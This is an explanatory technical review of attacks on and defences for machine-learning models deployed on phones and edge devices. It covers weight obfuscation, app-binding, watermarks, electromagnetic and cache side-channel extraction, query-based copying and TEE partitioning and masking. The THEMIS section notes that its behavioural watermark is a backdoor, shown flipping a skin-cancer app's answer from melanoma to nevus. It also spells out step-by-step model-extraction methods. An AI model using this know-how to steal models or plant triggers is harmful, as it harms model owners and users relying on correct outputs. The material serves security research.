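To find the extra layers, the program replaces each layer in turn with a step that copies its input to its output. If the model's answer stays the same, the layer was a decoy. The program then works out what each remaining layer does, either from the sizes of its inputs and outputs or by trying known operations until one produces the same result.

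DLModelExplorer extracted 98.76% of the weights in the ten models to within 0.0001 of their true values. It distinguished real layers from decoys with 99.89% accuracy and took 5 to 20 minutes per model.

### Splitting the disguise between two layers

Zhou and colleagues designed DynaMO so that the weights an attacker records are not the original ones. It multiplies one layer's weights by a secret number *a* and builds the matching division into the weights of a later layer. If the next layer simply divided its input by *a*, the additional division would stand out and reveal *a*.

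With two layers and nothing between them, the original model computes

*y* = *W*₂(*W*₁*x* + *b*₁) + *b*₂.

DynaMO stores *aW*₁, *ab*₁ and *W*₂/*a* in place of *W*₁, *b*₁ and *W*₂. The result is the same, because the two factors cancel:

(*W*₂/*a*)(*aW*₁*x* + *ab*₁) + *b*₂ = *y*.

Suppose *W*₁ = 3, *b*₁ = 1, *W*₂ = 2, *b*₂ = 0 and the input is 5. The first layer gives 16 and the second gives 32. With *a* = 4, the stored values become *W*₁ = 12, *b*₁ = 4 and *W*₂ = 0.5. The first layer then gives 64, but the second still gives 32. An attacker who stops the model between the layers sees the wrong intermediate result, and no step in the computation looks unusual.

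Real networks usually apply an operation called ReLU between layers, which replaces negative values with zero. Multiplying by a positive number before or after ReLU gives the same result, so the factors still cancel. Many mobile models use a version that also caps values at 6, so scaling can change which values are capped. For these models, DynaMO picks a factor *a* between 0 and 1 and applies the cap again after restoring the scale. If *a* is 0.5, a value of 8 becomes 4 and passes under the first cap. The later layer restores it to 8, and the second cap reduces it to 6, as in the original model.

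DynaMO can also assign the restoring step to one of the extra layers. Replacing that layer with a copying step then changes the model's output, so DLModelExplorer misclassifies the layer as real.

According to the survey by Huang and colleagues, DynaMO cut weight extraction from 98.76% to 52.52% and used 28.1% more memory. The attacker still gets about half the weights right, and the protected ones may be less safe than the extraction rate suggests, because it does not measure whether someone could use the copied model. In the example above, a thief who copies 12, 4 and 0.5 could get the same answers as the original model without knowing its weights, as long as the thief also kept the extra layers and worked out what each layer does. DynaMO does make the original weights harder to learn, which should help against attackers who compare them with public models.

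CustomDLCoder, a third tool from Zhou's group, removes the model file. It generates a C or C++ program that performs that particular model's computation, and the developer has to compile this program into the app. A search for model files, such as ModelXRay's, would then find nothing. The weights must still be somewhere in the compiled program, so an attacker who can analyse it may be able to recover them. The survey gives no extraction rate to compare with DynaMO's.

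### Tying a model to its app

MMGuard, a tool by Hua and colleagues, tries to make a stolen model useless outside its own app. Android developers sign their apps, and according to the survey by Huang and colleagues, MMGuard derives a key from signature information about the owner and the app. It alters the compiled model so that selected layers store their weights in a packed form and need the key as an additional input to recover them correctly. If someone moves the model to another app, the signature information there produces a different key, so the layers compute with the wrong weights and the predictions are useless.

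MMGuard also protects against tampering by computing the model's hash when the app starts and checking it against the expected value. If someone has altered the model, the check fails and the app stops before using it.

MMGuard's automatic protection worked on 37 of 43 apps, or 86%. Most of the failures involved models or operations that it did not support. It made initialisation 50% to 69% slower, adding 449 milliseconds on average. Users might hardly notice this delay in a phone app that initialises the model once at start-up, but they would notice it more on glasses that reload the model for each question.

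All the code that derives the key, checks the hash and unpacks the weights is on the phone, where an attacker can analyse or change it. They could presumably record the key or the unpacked weights while running the genuine app, and could remove the hash check to run an altered model. DeMistify's approach of calling the model through the genuine app should still work, because that app derives the correct key.

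### Whether raising the cost is enough

Huang and colleagues argue in their survey that all forms of obfuscation share a weakness. An obfuscated model has to give authorised users the same answers as the original, so the device must at some point carry out the original computation or an equivalent one. An attacker who observes the device at that point can record useful information, such as the weights, structure or intermediate results.

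The ModelObfuscator paper replies that an imperfect defence can still be worthwhile, because an attacker without a working automatic tool has to reverse engineer the compiled library, which takes considerable manual effort. This argument is reasonable for mass copying, since a thief who wants models from thousands of apps needs a program that works on all of them and would probably skip any app that took a day of manual work. It is much weaker for a single valuable model. If developing the model cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a competitor can afford to pay an engineer for several weeks.

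Attacks also become easier once someone automates them. ModelObfuscator stopped every tool its developers tried in 2023, but by 2024 DLModelExplorer could undo its obfuscation in 20 minutes or less. Using such a tool takes much less expertise than building one. Obfuscation therefore seems worthwhile when it adds 1% to running time, if the developer doesn't rely on it to protect a valuable secret for years. Some designs add hardware protection by keeping a few essential numbers in a trusted execution environment.

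### Marking a model to recognise a copy

A watermark helps an owner recognise a stolen model after the other defences have failed. Some watermarks are patterns in the weights, which the owner can check only by reading the suspected copy. A thief can prevent this by encrypting it. Others are unusual behaviour, such as a particular wrong answer to any image with a small square in one corner. The owner then only has to query the suspected copy. (Fragile watermarks, which stop working when someone alters the model, serve to detect tampering.)

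THEMIS adds a behavioural watermark to models already inside finished apps. Huang and colleagues intend it for app stores, because many developers don't know how to watermark a model or don't realise that someone could steal it. The store would extract the model from a submitted app with the developer's permission, watermark it and put it back. It would also keep a database of trigger images and expected answers, which it could use to check other apps for copies.

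To add the watermark, THEMIS first has to make the model writable. Google's tools can load and run a TFLite file but not edit it or convert it back to its original form. THEMIS uses the public description of the file's layout to generate code that reads each part of the file, and adds code that writes each part back. It loads the whole model into editable objects and saves these as a new file. This takes less than 20 seconds on average for models up to 30 MB.

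Next, the program has to find weights that produce the watermark. Developers would normally train a model on trigger images, but TFLite models don't support the calculations that training requires. THEMIS instead solves for the weights of a single layer, usually the last one, which turns the model's internal description of an image into a score for each possible answer. For a set of trigger images, this layer computes

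*Y* = *XW* + *b*,

where each row of *X* describes one image and each row of *Y* contains its scores. The highest score determines the model's answer. Suppose that a picture of a dress with the trigger scores 9 for "dress" and 2 for "shirt", and the owner wants the answer "shirt". THEMIS swaps the two scores. After doing this for every trigger image, it has a new table of scores, *Y*′, and calculates new weights

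*W*′ = *X*⁺(*Y*′ − *b*).

Here *X*⁺ is the Moore–Penrose inverse, which exists for any matrix and gives the weights that fit the desired scores most closely. THEMIS writes *W*′ into the model. The calculation uses only the trigger images, so it does not guarantee that the model's outputs for other images will stay the same.

The method needs examples of what the model recognises, but an app store doesn't have the developer's training data. If the app includes a list of labels, the store can look for suitable images online. Without labels, THEMIS has the model classify random pictures from a public collection of 14 million AI-generated images. It then extracts the patterns shared by pictures that received the same answer and uses them to create new examples.

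Huang and colleagues tested this on three model architectures, each trained on four sets of images. The table gives the results across the twelve combinations.

| Data available for the watermark | Trigger images that got the watermark answer: average (lowest) | Accuracy lost, in percentage points: average (highest) |
|---|---|---|
| All training images | 96.6% (92.6%) | 0.4 (0.9) |
| A tenth of the training images | 91.8% (86.6%) | 4.3 (6.7) |
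| No labels or training images | 85.4% (80.1%) | 8.1 (12.8) |

The watermark barely reduces accuracy when the training data are available, but the losses are serious when they are not. The largest was in a traffic-sign model whose accuracy fell from 88.06% to 75.30%, so that it misread about one sign in four instead of one in eight. A developer might reasonably prefer the risk of theft to a loss that large.

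### Testing suspected copies and real apps

An owner also needs a rule for deciding whether a suspected model is a copy. Huang and colleagues compared 100 watermarked models with 100 clean ones and decided to count a suspected model as a copy if it gives the watermark answer to more than 40% of the trigger images.

They then used three published methods to train imitations on the watermarked models' answers. The imitations gave the watermark answer to between 83% and 94% of the trigger images, well above the threshold. These rates are surprisingly high, because an imitation should learn to react to the trigger only if something like it appears in the training queries. The paper does not explain how the watermark survived. The researchers made all these copies in the laboratory and had used the full training data to watermark the originals. The rates might be lower for a model that an app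 store watermarked without any data.

The 403 apps from Google Play were a more realistic test of whether THEMIS can add a watermark. It succeeded on 327 (81.14%), meaning that the app still ran and gave the expected answers to trigger images. The researchers attribute the failures to encrypted models they could not extract and to code that stops a modified app from running. Since they failed to extract only two encrypted models, this code must account for nearly all of the 76 failures. An app store working with the developer could avoid this problem. The paper reports no accuracy figures for the real apps, so it is unknown how much worse they became at their normal tasks.

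One of the apps recognises skin cancer and has more than 100,000 downloads. Its model was encrypted and had no list of labels, yet THEMIS processed the whole app in less than five minutes. In the paper's demonstration, the trigger changes the app's answer from melanoma to nevus, an ordinary mole, and a traffic-sign app's answer from "stop" to "go straight".

A behavioural watermark is technically a backdoor, and it could do the same harm if an attacker learned the trigger. THEMIS could also help attackers plant backdoors. Huang and colleagues propose restricting the tool to authorised app stores, but they have published its code.

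### How a thief can defeat the watermark

A thief may disable the watermark by converting the stolen model to another format. Conversion may change how the device rounds the weights or prepares the image, so the model may stop reacting to the trigger even if it still answers ordinary images correctly. However, Huang and colleagues watermarked a crop-disease model from one app by converting it from PyTorch Mobile to TFLite and back, and the watermark still worked afterward. One app is too little evidence to tell how often watermarks survive conversion.

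The thief can also leave the model alone and change the app around it, which Huang and colleagues call input–output mediation in their survey. Cropping or blurring each photograph might remove a small trigger while barely affecting normal use. Changing the output can also work. If the original model names the type of skin lesion but the thief's app shows only whether to see a doctor, the owner may be unable to tell which type the model chose.

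Retraining might also remove the watermark. The THEMIS paper tests neither retraining nor pruning (removing weights that contribute little), on the grounds that TFLite models are read-only and cannot be trained. This reasoning is hard to accept because THEMIS itself makes these models writable, and REOM could convert most of the models in its test to a trainable form. The watermark is also confined to one layer, so retraining only that layer might remove it.

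Even a watermark that survives all this does not stop anyone from copying or using the model. The owner still has to find the suspected app, query it and persuade an app store or a court. If a thief uses the model only internally, the owner cannot query it. A thief can also add a second watermark and claim to be the owner, so the real owner needs a dated record, perhaps held by the app store, showing whose watermark came first.

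## Copying a model through physical signals and queries

Even if a developer encrypts the model file, locks the chip's memory and erases every decrypted copy, the device still has to run the model and return answers. An attacker without the model file can measure the chip's side channels while the model runs or train an imitation on its answers (query-based extraction).

### Why a chip's signals depend on the model

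A chip moves and stores numbers with small bursts of current, which create an electromagnetic signal that a nearby probe can pick up. *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) uses two standard rules to predict the signal's strength. When a number moves between parts of the chip, the signal grows with how many ones are in its binary form. When a new number overwrites an old one, the signal grows with how many bits change. Moving 15 (1111 in binary) should therefore give a slightly stronger signal than moving 8 (1000). Activity elsewhere on the chip hides such a small difference in a single recording, but an attacker can find it by comparing thousands or millions of recordings.

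The type and size of a layer have a much more visible effect. A layer with more multiplications takes longer, and in a recording, multiplications look different from the activation function, the step that follows each neuron's sum. Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2018) explain in *CSI Neural Network* that some activation functions need exponentials and divisions, whose running time depends on the input. Each function therefore has its own timing pattern.

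Software can observe another signal without a probe. Programs on the same processor share a cache, a small fast memory for recently used code and data. A malicious program can time its own memory accesses to tell what another program has just used. *Cache Telepathy* (2020) exploits the way neural networks spend much of their time multiplying large matrices, which the software splits into tiles. The number of tiles depends on the size of the matrices, which depends on the size of the layers. The weights don't normally affect this number, so the attack recovers only the architecture.

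An architecture consists of a few settings per layer, while a model can have thousands to billions of weights. Someone who knows only the architecture still has to train the model. But most attacks on weights start from a known architecture, so attackers often have to recover it first.

### Recovering the architecture

The Edge TPU is a Google chip that runs neural networks on small devices. Google has not published its internal design, but in *TPUXtract*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) recovered the layer settings of models running on it from the chip's radio emissions.

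The researchers worked through the unknown model one layer at a time. For each layer, they ran a test version with each of the 5,530 plausible settings on the same device, recorded the emissions, and kept the setting whose emissions best matched the unknown model's. Guessing two layers together would have required testing about 30 million combinations. Earlier attacks often trained a classifier on recordings of known models, and these failed when a layer had settings missing from the training data.

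The researchers tested 18 models with 28 to 242 layers each and recovered every setting correctly in 14 of them. The average accuracy was 99.91%, and the errors were small. For example, they identified a layer with 965 nodes in one model as having 963. Each layer took about three hours, so a 75-layer model would take more than nine days and the 242-layer model about a month.

The 99.91% figure does not cover how the layers are connected. In 17 of the 18 models, some layers combine the outputs of several earlier ones. Kurian and colleagues can find some of these connections by setting the weights of earlier layers to zero, but they did not explain how an attacker would do this to a real product. The method also fails for layers that join outputs end to end. For the accuracy test, they assumed the attacker guesses the connections correctly.

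The attacker also has to open the device and run other models on it. This was easy on the development board in the experiment, but a locked consumer product might not run them.

Cache attacks don't require opening the device, but the malicious program has to run on the same processor as the model. According to Nayan and colleagues, *Cache Telepathy* also requires the two programs to share memory. Its experiments used a desktop computer. For phones, Huang and colleagues list DeepCache, a cache attack on models compiled into program code. Compiling a model, as CustomDLCoder does, therefore removes the model file but may not remove the cache signals.

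### Recovering the weights

A neuron multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products. If the chip does this one product at a time, the running total after step *j* is

*s*ⱼ = *s*ⱼ₋₁ + *w*ⱼ*x*ⱼ.

The attacker feeds the device many known inputs and records the signal for each. To find *w*₁, they calculate the total that each possible value would produce for each input, and predict the signal from the bits of that total. With enough recordings, the predictions for the correct value match the measured signal better than those for any wrong value. Once the attacker knows *w*₁, they can calculate *s*₁ and repeat the procedure for *w*₂.

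The attack is feasible because it recovers the weights one at a time. Nine 16-bit weights have 2¹⁴⁴ possible combinations, but finding them separately takes at most 9 × 2¹⁶ guesses, or about 590,000.

Batina and colleagues used this method on two microcontrollers, an 8-bit AVR and a 32-bit Arm Cortex-M3. They recovered the number of layers and neurons, the activation functions and the weights, without any training data. The weights were only approximate, but small errors matter far less in a neural network than in a secret key, which is useless if one bit is wrong. For example, a weight of 0.8906 works about as well as one of 0.89.

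In one test, researchers copied a network that recognises handwritten digits, with four hidden layers of 200 neurons and about 279,000 weights. The copy was 98.15% accurate, compared with 98.16% for the original. Copying a small network for colour photographs took about 50,000 recordings, and the copy was 78.11% accurate, compared with 78.47% for the original.

Kurian and colleagues say that weight extraction failed on the 32-bit chip, which contradicts Batina and colleagues' results for that chip. *BlackJack* (2023), a paper on a defence, gives the attack some independent support by reproducing it as a baseline for its own tests.

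Graphics chips are harder targets because they run many calculations at once. Horvath and colleagues attacked two small Nvidia computers made for robots, cameras and similar devices. They had to know the model's architecture, study an identical device first and remove the heatsink to reach the chip. Their target was a version of EfficientNet, a common image network, with random weights.

| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
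|---|---|---|
| Weight format | 16-bit | 8-bit |
| Layers attacked successfully | 2 | 1 |
| Weights and biases recovered | 9,564 | 316 |
| Recordings needed, at most | 20 million | 3 million |
| Time to collect recordings | 10 days | 1 day |
| Time to align recordings | 1–2 days | 1 day |
| Computing time per weight | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |

(*Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey, gives a figure of about 15 million recordings for the Jetson Nano.)

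The Orin Nano multiplies four pairs of 8-bit numbers in a single instruction and adds up the results, so in most layers the attacker has to guess four 8-bit weights together. One such weight should be easier to find than a 16-bit one because it has only 256 possible values, but four together have 2³², or about 4 billion, combinations. In the first layer, the attacker can choose inputs in which three of the four numbers are zero, leaving one weight to guess. This is harder in deeper layers because their inputs come from the layers before them.

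Horvath and colleagues did not copy a whole model. They write that this would take more computing power than they had, though a well-funded company or state could manage it. At six minutes per weight, copying a million weights would take more than 11 years on a single setup, or about six weeks on a hundred. Copying a model with 2 billion weights, like the one Qualcomm and PrismML showed on smart glasses, would take almost 23,000 years on a single setup at the same rate.

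This is a rough extrapolation, because none of these teams attacked a language model or smart glasses. Language models also consist largely of matrix multiplications, so their weights presumably leak in the same way. Very low-precision formats might make the attack easier, because four ternary weights have only 81 possible combinations. Horvath and colleagues chose 8-bit and 16-bit weights because they considered them harder to attack. For now, an attacker who wants a language model from a phone would do better to look for a readable copy in memory.

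Side channels can also expose the user's data. Batina and colleagues found that an attacker who already knows a network can recover its input from a single recording. *Leaking at the Edge*, by Pankner, Gnad and colleagues, targets inputs on the Edge TPU and notes that edge devices often process biometric or medical data. A thief with a copy of a health monitor's model might therefore learn something about the wearer.

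### Learning a model from its answers

Queries alone can reveal every weight in a very simple model. A linear layer with *n* inputs and one output computes

*y* = *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*.

The *n* weights and the bias *b* make *n* + 1 unknowns. If the attacker sets every input to zero, the output is *b*. If they set input *i* to 1 and the rest to zero, the output is *w*ᵢ + *b*. So *n* + 1 queries are enough, provided the answers are exact. For example, with two inputs, if the queries (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) return 5, 8 and 3, then *b* = 5, *w*₁ = 3 and *w*₂ = −2. Any *n* + 1 queries that give independent equations also work, but fewer always leave at least one unknown undetermined. A layer with many outputs needs no additional queries, because each query returns all of them.

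Deep networks are much harder to solve this way. With ReLU between the layers, the network behaves like a linear layer only within a small region of inputs, and each region has different combined weights. The attacker has to find the boundaries between regions and work out which neuron causes each one. Different weights can also give identical outputs, as DynaMO's scaling shows, so the attacker can at best recover an equivalent network.

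In a quantized model, rounding may leave the output unchanged after a small change to the input, so an attacker learns little from comparing the two outputs.

A model that returns only a label reveals even less. If there are ten possible labels, each answer carries at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of information. A million 8-bit weights contain 8 million bits, so determining all of them would take at least 2.4 million queries, even if every answer carried the maximum.

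But most attackers don't need the exact weights. They can send the model many inputs, record the answers and train a substitute on the pairs. Nayan and colleagues credit Tramèr and colleagues with the first attack of this kind on online services, and note that it still works when the service returns only labels. A later method, Knockoff Nets, needs neither the original training data nor knowledge of the model's type. It uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to choose its queries. ML-Stealer generates its own inputs and produced copies with up to 93.6% accuracy.

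A copy can be highly accurate on ordinary inputs without having learned what made the original model valuable. For example, a copy of a heart monitor's model could agree with the original on nearly all normal heartbeats but miss a rare arrhythmia that wasn't in the queries.

Nayan and colleagues doubt that this kind of copying is practical on small devices. Even an efficient attack may take 10,000 queries, which would noticeably increase power use, and a defender might detect and stop it. This is a good argument when the attacker is secretly using someone else's device, but an attacker who owns the device can plug it into a charger and, at ten answers a second, finish 10,000 queries in 17 minutes.

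### Trying the attacks on real models

Most of these results come from the people who invented the attacks. To see how well published methods work on real models, Nayan and colleagues collected about 210,000 Android apps from 2020 onward and found 16,500 models in them, about 3,000 of them unique. Two graduate students had up to a week to get each project's public code working. The two hardware-signal methods they got working failed on the models from the apps.

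DeepSniffer infers a model's layers from its memory traffic. Researchers reproduced its published results, but it failed on the real models they tried because the log files were incompatible. DeepSteal recovers information about a model's weights by disturbing bits in memory. The researchers could not run those models with it because it supported only a few outdated hardware designs.

Query-based copying was little more successful. Only eight of the 3,000 models were in the format required by ML-Doctor, a toolkit for such attacks, and none of the eight loaded. The researchers did get copies with 92% to 94% accuracy in the toolkit's original test setting, but there the attacker had data similar to the original training data.

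They also tried ModelXtractor on ten randomly chosen encrypted models, but it produced no complete, usable model. Some apps blocked the tool, and others required registration, an obstacle Sun and colleagues had also run into.

These failures show that someone who downloads a research tool can't expect it to work on a current app. They are much weaker evidence about whether the underlying attacks are possible, because incompatible files and old code don't stop a chip from leaking information, and an expert with a particular target could rewrite the tool. The tests also covered none of the electromagnetic attacks, because Nayan and colleagues found no public code for the one by Batina and colleagues, and *TPUXtract* came out after the Nayan review.

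### What the defences cost

Chip designers have protected secret keys against side channels for decades, and many of their methods also work for neural networks. One is to shuffle the multiplications in a layer. Their order doesn't affect the result, so the device can choose a new random order for every run, and the attacker no longer knows which weight is being used at a given moment. With 100 multiplications, any particular one happens at that moment in only 1% of runs, which weakens the correlation about a hundredfold. The number of recordings needed grows with the square of that factor, so the attacker needs about 10,000 times as many. Adding up the signal over the whole layer can reduce this to roughly 100 times as many, so shuffling makes copying slower but not impossible.

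*BlackJack* builds shuffling into the hardware. Without shuffling, the attack by Batina and colleagues copies networks with less than 1% loss of accuracy, but one network rebuilt from weights recovered despite the shuffling was only 11.7% accurate. Because the defence needs special hardware, a manufacturer presumably can't add it to watches it has already sold.

With masking, the device doesn't compute *xw* directly. It picks a fresh random number *m* for each run and computes

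*x*(*w* + *m*) − *xm*.

The result is the same, but the chip doesn't handle *xw* itself until it combines the two parts, which practical designs delay as long as possible. Masking doubles the multiplications and requires a steady supply of random numbers. Horvath and colleagues warn that the slowdown may rule it out for real-time systems, and Huckelberry and colleagues considered it infeasible on microcontrollers. Microcontrollers, from which researchers have copied whole networks, are therefore also the chips least able to use this protection.

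Horvath and colleagues suggest a countermeasure with lower overhead for 16-bit models. The chip normally starts each sum at zero and adds the bias at the end. If it started with the bias, an attacker would have to guess the bias and the first weight together, which would raise the number of combinations from 2¹⁶ to 2³². However, the Orin Nano's 8-bit format stores biases in a form that rules this out, and the EfficientNet layers in the experiment normally have no biases.

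Kurian and colleagues propose defending the Edge TPU by inserting dummy operations, changing the order of layers between runs, or running other calculations at the same time. They did not measure the overhead, but extra calculations take time and use battery. Shielding the chip can also weaken its emissions. When Horvath and colleagues reported their attack, Nvidia advised users to prevent physical access, which is reasonable for a camera in a locked cabinet but impossible for glasses that the attacker has bought.

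Some defences against query-based copying look for suspicious queries. PRADA raises an alarm when a series of queries has an unusual statistical pattern. In tests, it often detected attacks with 100% accuracy. Attackers can avoid detection by sending ordinary public images.

Other defences give misleading answers. Adaptive Misinformation returns wrong answers to inputs that look unlike the training data, and in its developers' tests it reduced the accuracy of the attacker's copy to 14.3%. Prediction Poisoning slightly distorts the scores returned with each answer. Nayan and colleagues found that both defences reduced the original model's accuracy on standard test data by less than 1%. But on a small image network, Adaptive Misinformation raised energy use from 0.77 to 29.24 joules, and Prediction Poisoning raised it from 0.42 to 33.47 joules. They measured this with a tool for Intel processors,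 so the figures for a watch would differ, but an increase of 38 to 80 times would be hard for any small battery to sustain.

Deliberately wrong answers are also risky in a medical device, because a real but unusual heartbeat may look unlike the training data and trigger one. Patients with such heartbeats are the ones who most need a correct answer.

Limiting the number of queries takes almost no computation, but the owner of a phone might reset the counter by reinstalling the app, or remove the check altogether. A limit on the device therefore needs a counter that the owner can't change, and ordinary app code can't provide one.

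## Running the model inside protected hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) can keep both a query counter and the model itself out of the owner's reach. In their survey, Huang and colleagues describe three ways to protect the model. The device can run the whole model inside the TEE, or run only selected parts there and leave the rest in ordinary memory. It can also disguise the weights inside the TEE, send the heavy arithmetic to an unprotected accelerator (a graphics chip or NPU), and restore the correct result inside the TEE.

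Designers generally assume that the attacker sees everything outside the TEE, including the accelerator's memory, and nothing inside it. They want this attacker to be no better off than someone with black-box access, who can only send inputs and read answers. A TEE can't do much better than that, because the model still has to answer queries.

### The whole model inside

Offline Model Guard, a system by Bayerl and colleagues, follows the basic procedure for running a model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). The TEE first proves to the developer, through remote attestation, that it is running the expected code. The device then receives the encrypted model, and the TEE decrypts it. The TEE takes in the inputs, runs every layer, and releases only the answer. The readable model never enters ordinary memory, so ModelXtractor would not be able to copy it from there.

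Running a model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) can make it up to 50 times slower, according to *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023). A conventional TEE has little memory and can't use the device's accelerator. Protected accelerators exist, but *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) notes that mature support for them is largely limited to recent Nvidia server chips.

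When a model doesn't fit in secure memory, the TEE has to load it piece by piece. T-Slices, for example, cuts the layers into slices that fit, loads them in turn, and keeps the others encrypted in ordinary memory. This loading slows language models most, because producing each token usually takes nearly all the weights. To run the 1-bit model from the smart-glasses demonstration at the same speed, a TEE that kept none of it in secure memory between tokens would have to load and decrypt about 6.6 GB a second.

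### Keeping only some parts inside

DarkneTZ, by Mo and colleagues, avoids most of this work by estimating how much each layer reveals about private data and running only the most sensitive layers in the TEE. In a typical setup, the accelerator computes the early layers and passes its intermediate result into the TEE in a single transfer. The TEE then computes the last layer or layers and returns the answer.

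Other systems protect different parts of the model. Serdab protects the first layers, SOTER a random selection of middle layers, and Magnitude the weights with the largest absolute values. NNSplitter hides the smallest share, 0.002% of the weights. According to Huang and colleagues, the model is only 10% accurate without them.

These designs assume that a model with missing parts is of little use to a thief. But developers often start from a public model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own data. A thief can download the same public model and use it to fill in the missing parts.

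Zhang and colleagues tested this on five designs: DarkneTZ, Serdab, SOTER, Magnitude and ShadowNet. They built a starting copy from the exposed weights and the public model, then trained it on the protected model's answers to a set of queries less than 1% the size of the developer's training set.

The resulting copies were 3.76 to 3.92 times as accurate as copies made with black-box access, compared with 4.24 times for copies of an unprotected model. The five designs therefore removed only about 10% to 15% of the attacker's gain from having the device.

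The exposed weights also helped attackers with membership inference, working out whether a particular record was in the training data. For a medical model, this could reveal that someone was a patient. With these weights, the attack was 1.16 to 1.28 times as accurate as with black-box access, compared with 1.36 times for an unprotected model.

Moving more layers into the TEE helps, but Zhang and colleagues found no general rule for how many are enough. The number varied so much between models and datasets that each developer would have to run the attacks on their own model. The researchers attribute the problem to fine-tuning a model before dividing it, which can spread private information through all its weights.

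The ratios also depend on how weak the black-box attacker is. More queries would make the black-box copy more accurate and lower the ratios, without making the partitioned designs any safer.

*MirageNet* (Zheng, Li and Ding, 2026) describes another weakness of NNSplitter. A trained model's weights form a smooth curve when sorted by value. The values that NNSplitter substitutes for the hidden weights disturb this curve and show up as clusters, so an attacker can identify those weights and retrain only them.

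### Dividing the model before training it

Zhang and colleagues designed TEESlice to separate the private part of the model before training instead of after. The developer adds small private sections, called slices, to a public model and trains only the slices on the private data. The slices start out large enough for the model to reach full accuracy, and an automatic procedure then removes as much of them as it can while keeping the loss of accuracy within a set limit. On the device, the slices run inside the TEE and the public model runs on the accelerator.

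With TEESlice, an attacker who copies everything outside the TEE gets a model that was already free to download. In its developers' tests, a model protected by TEESlice was as hard to steal as one running entirely inside the TEE. TEESlice also had less than a tenth of the overhead of earlier partitioned designs in those tests, with no measurable loss of accuracy.

The slices' results still pass through the public model, so TEESlice has to encrypt them before they leave the TEE. In *Amulet*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) consider repeated exchanges with the TEE to be TEESlice's main drawback, because the number of exchanges grows with the number of protected layers. Developers also can't apply TEESlice to a model that has already been trained.

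### Sending out masked weights

Masking works on finished models. Suppose a neuron has the private weights (1.0, 2.1) and receives the input (2, 1). The correct result is 2 × 1.0 + 1 × 2.1 = 4.1. The TEE multiplies the weights by a secret factor of 3 and gives the accelerator (3.0, 6.3). The accelerator computes 2 × 3.0 + 1 × 6.3 = 12.3, and the TEE divides by 3 to get 4.1.

A stronger mask would add a fresh random number to every weight. If *X* is the input, *W* the weights and *R* the random numbers, the accelerator would compute *X*(*W* + *R*), and the TEE would subtract *XR* to get *XW*. But computing *XR* takes as much work as computing *XW*, so this would save the TEE no work compared with running the layer itself.

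Designers therefore use masks with a simple structure. For *m* inputs and an *n* × *n* table of weights, the accelerator does about *mn*² multiplications. If the mask scales each column by a different number, undoing it takes only *mn* divisions. In BERT-Base, a language model with 110 million weights, *n* is 768 for many layers, so undoing the mask takes roughly 1/768 as many operations as the multiplication itself. The TEE can also shuffle the columns, which takes even less computation to undo. Attackers look for the regularities that make these masks easy to undo.

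### ArrowMatch

*Game of Arrows*, a 2025 paper by Wang and colleagues, identified such a regularity. According to Liu and colleagues, it treats each column of weights as an arrow with a length and a direction. Fine-tuning usually changes the direction only slightly. Scaling changes the arrow's length but not its direction, and shuffling only moves the arrow to another place in the table.

In the example, suppose the public model has the weights (1.0, 2.0) where the private one has (1.0, 2.1). The attacker compares the public weights with the masked ones, (3.0, 6.3), by computing the cosine of the angle between them:

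(1.0 × 3.0 + 2.0 × 6.3) / (√5 × √48.69) ≈ 0.9998.

A cosine of 1 means that two arrows point in exactly the same direction, so multiplying by 3 has hidden almost nothing.

The ArrowMatch attack compares the direction of each masked column with that of every public column, then uses the matches to put the columns back in order. Each column is a vector of 768 numbers, and the cosine between unrelated vectors of that size is usually close to 0, so the true match stands out. If the vectors had only two numbers each, unrelated ones may line up by chance.

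The lengths are still unknown, but the public model's lengths are a good first guess. Shrinking (3.0, 6.3) to the length of the public model's (1.0, 2.0) gives about (0.96, 2.02). Both numbers are about 4% too small, and the attacker can correct this by briefly training the copy on the protected model's answers.

Liu and colleagues report that ArrowMatch exposed this weakness in five widely used masking schemes. The attacker needs a related public model to compare the arrows with. Training a model from scratch leaves the attacker without one, but it takes much more data and computing power than fine-tuning.

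### ArrowCloak

The same researchers proposed a repair, ArrowCloak, which changes the directions as well. It chooses one secret arrow *v* for each layer and adds a different multiple of it to each column. If *w*ᵢ is a column of private weights, the accelerator receives

*p*ᵢ*w*ᵢ + *q*ᵢ*v*,

where *p*ᵢ and *q*ᵢ are secret numbers, and ArrowCloak then shuffles the columns. With *p* = 3, *q* = 2 and *v* = (4, −3), the private weights (1.0, 2.1) become (11.0, 0.3). Their cosine with the public weights falls to 0.47.

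For the input (2, 1), the accelerator now computes 22.3. The TEE multiplies the input by *v*, which gives 5, then subtracts 2 × 5 and divides by 3 to get 4.1 again. It can reuse the 5 for every column in the layer, so the correction still takes little computation.

Huang and colleagues report that ArrowCloak increased the difference in direction more than 900-fold. It took 46% longer to run than a comparable system without masking, and restoring the results took 40.7% of the total running time.

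*Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026), by a Tsinghua University team separate from the one behind ModelObfuscator, measured the slowdown in more detail. In the team's prototype, one block of BERT-Base took 923 milliseconds with ArrowCloak. The graphics chip's arithmetic took only 6 milliseconds, while moving data between the chip and the TEE took 390 and restoring the results took 461. The TEE side ran in Python, so a finished product should be much faster, but the breakdown still shows why designers try so hard to reduce the number of exchanges.

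### A proof that pointed the wrong way

The ArrowCloak paper also argued that recovering the weights is as hard as solving Learning with Errors (LWE), a mathematical problem that many modern encryption schemes rely on. In LWE, an attacker sees a table of random numbers *A* and a result *b* = *As* + *e*, calculated modulo a fixed number, and has to find the secret *s* despite the small random errors *e*. Nobody knows an efficient way to find *s*.

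Liu and colleagues found that ArrowCloak's designers had rewritten its equation in the notation of LWE. At best, this shows that someone who can solve LWE can break ArrowCloak, but it doesn't rule out an easier attack. To prove that breaking ArrowCloak is as hard as solving LWE, the designers would have had to show that anyone who can break ArrowCloak can also solve LWE.

The rewriting had other errors. To turn the weights into whole numbers, the designers multiplied each table by a scaling factor, so the product of two tables contains the factor twice and no longer matches the other side of the equation. LWE also requires *A* to be random and independent of the errors, but here both come from the private model. In a July 2026 preprint on another system, MOSAIC, Chiang and colleagues independently pointed out a flaw in the argument.

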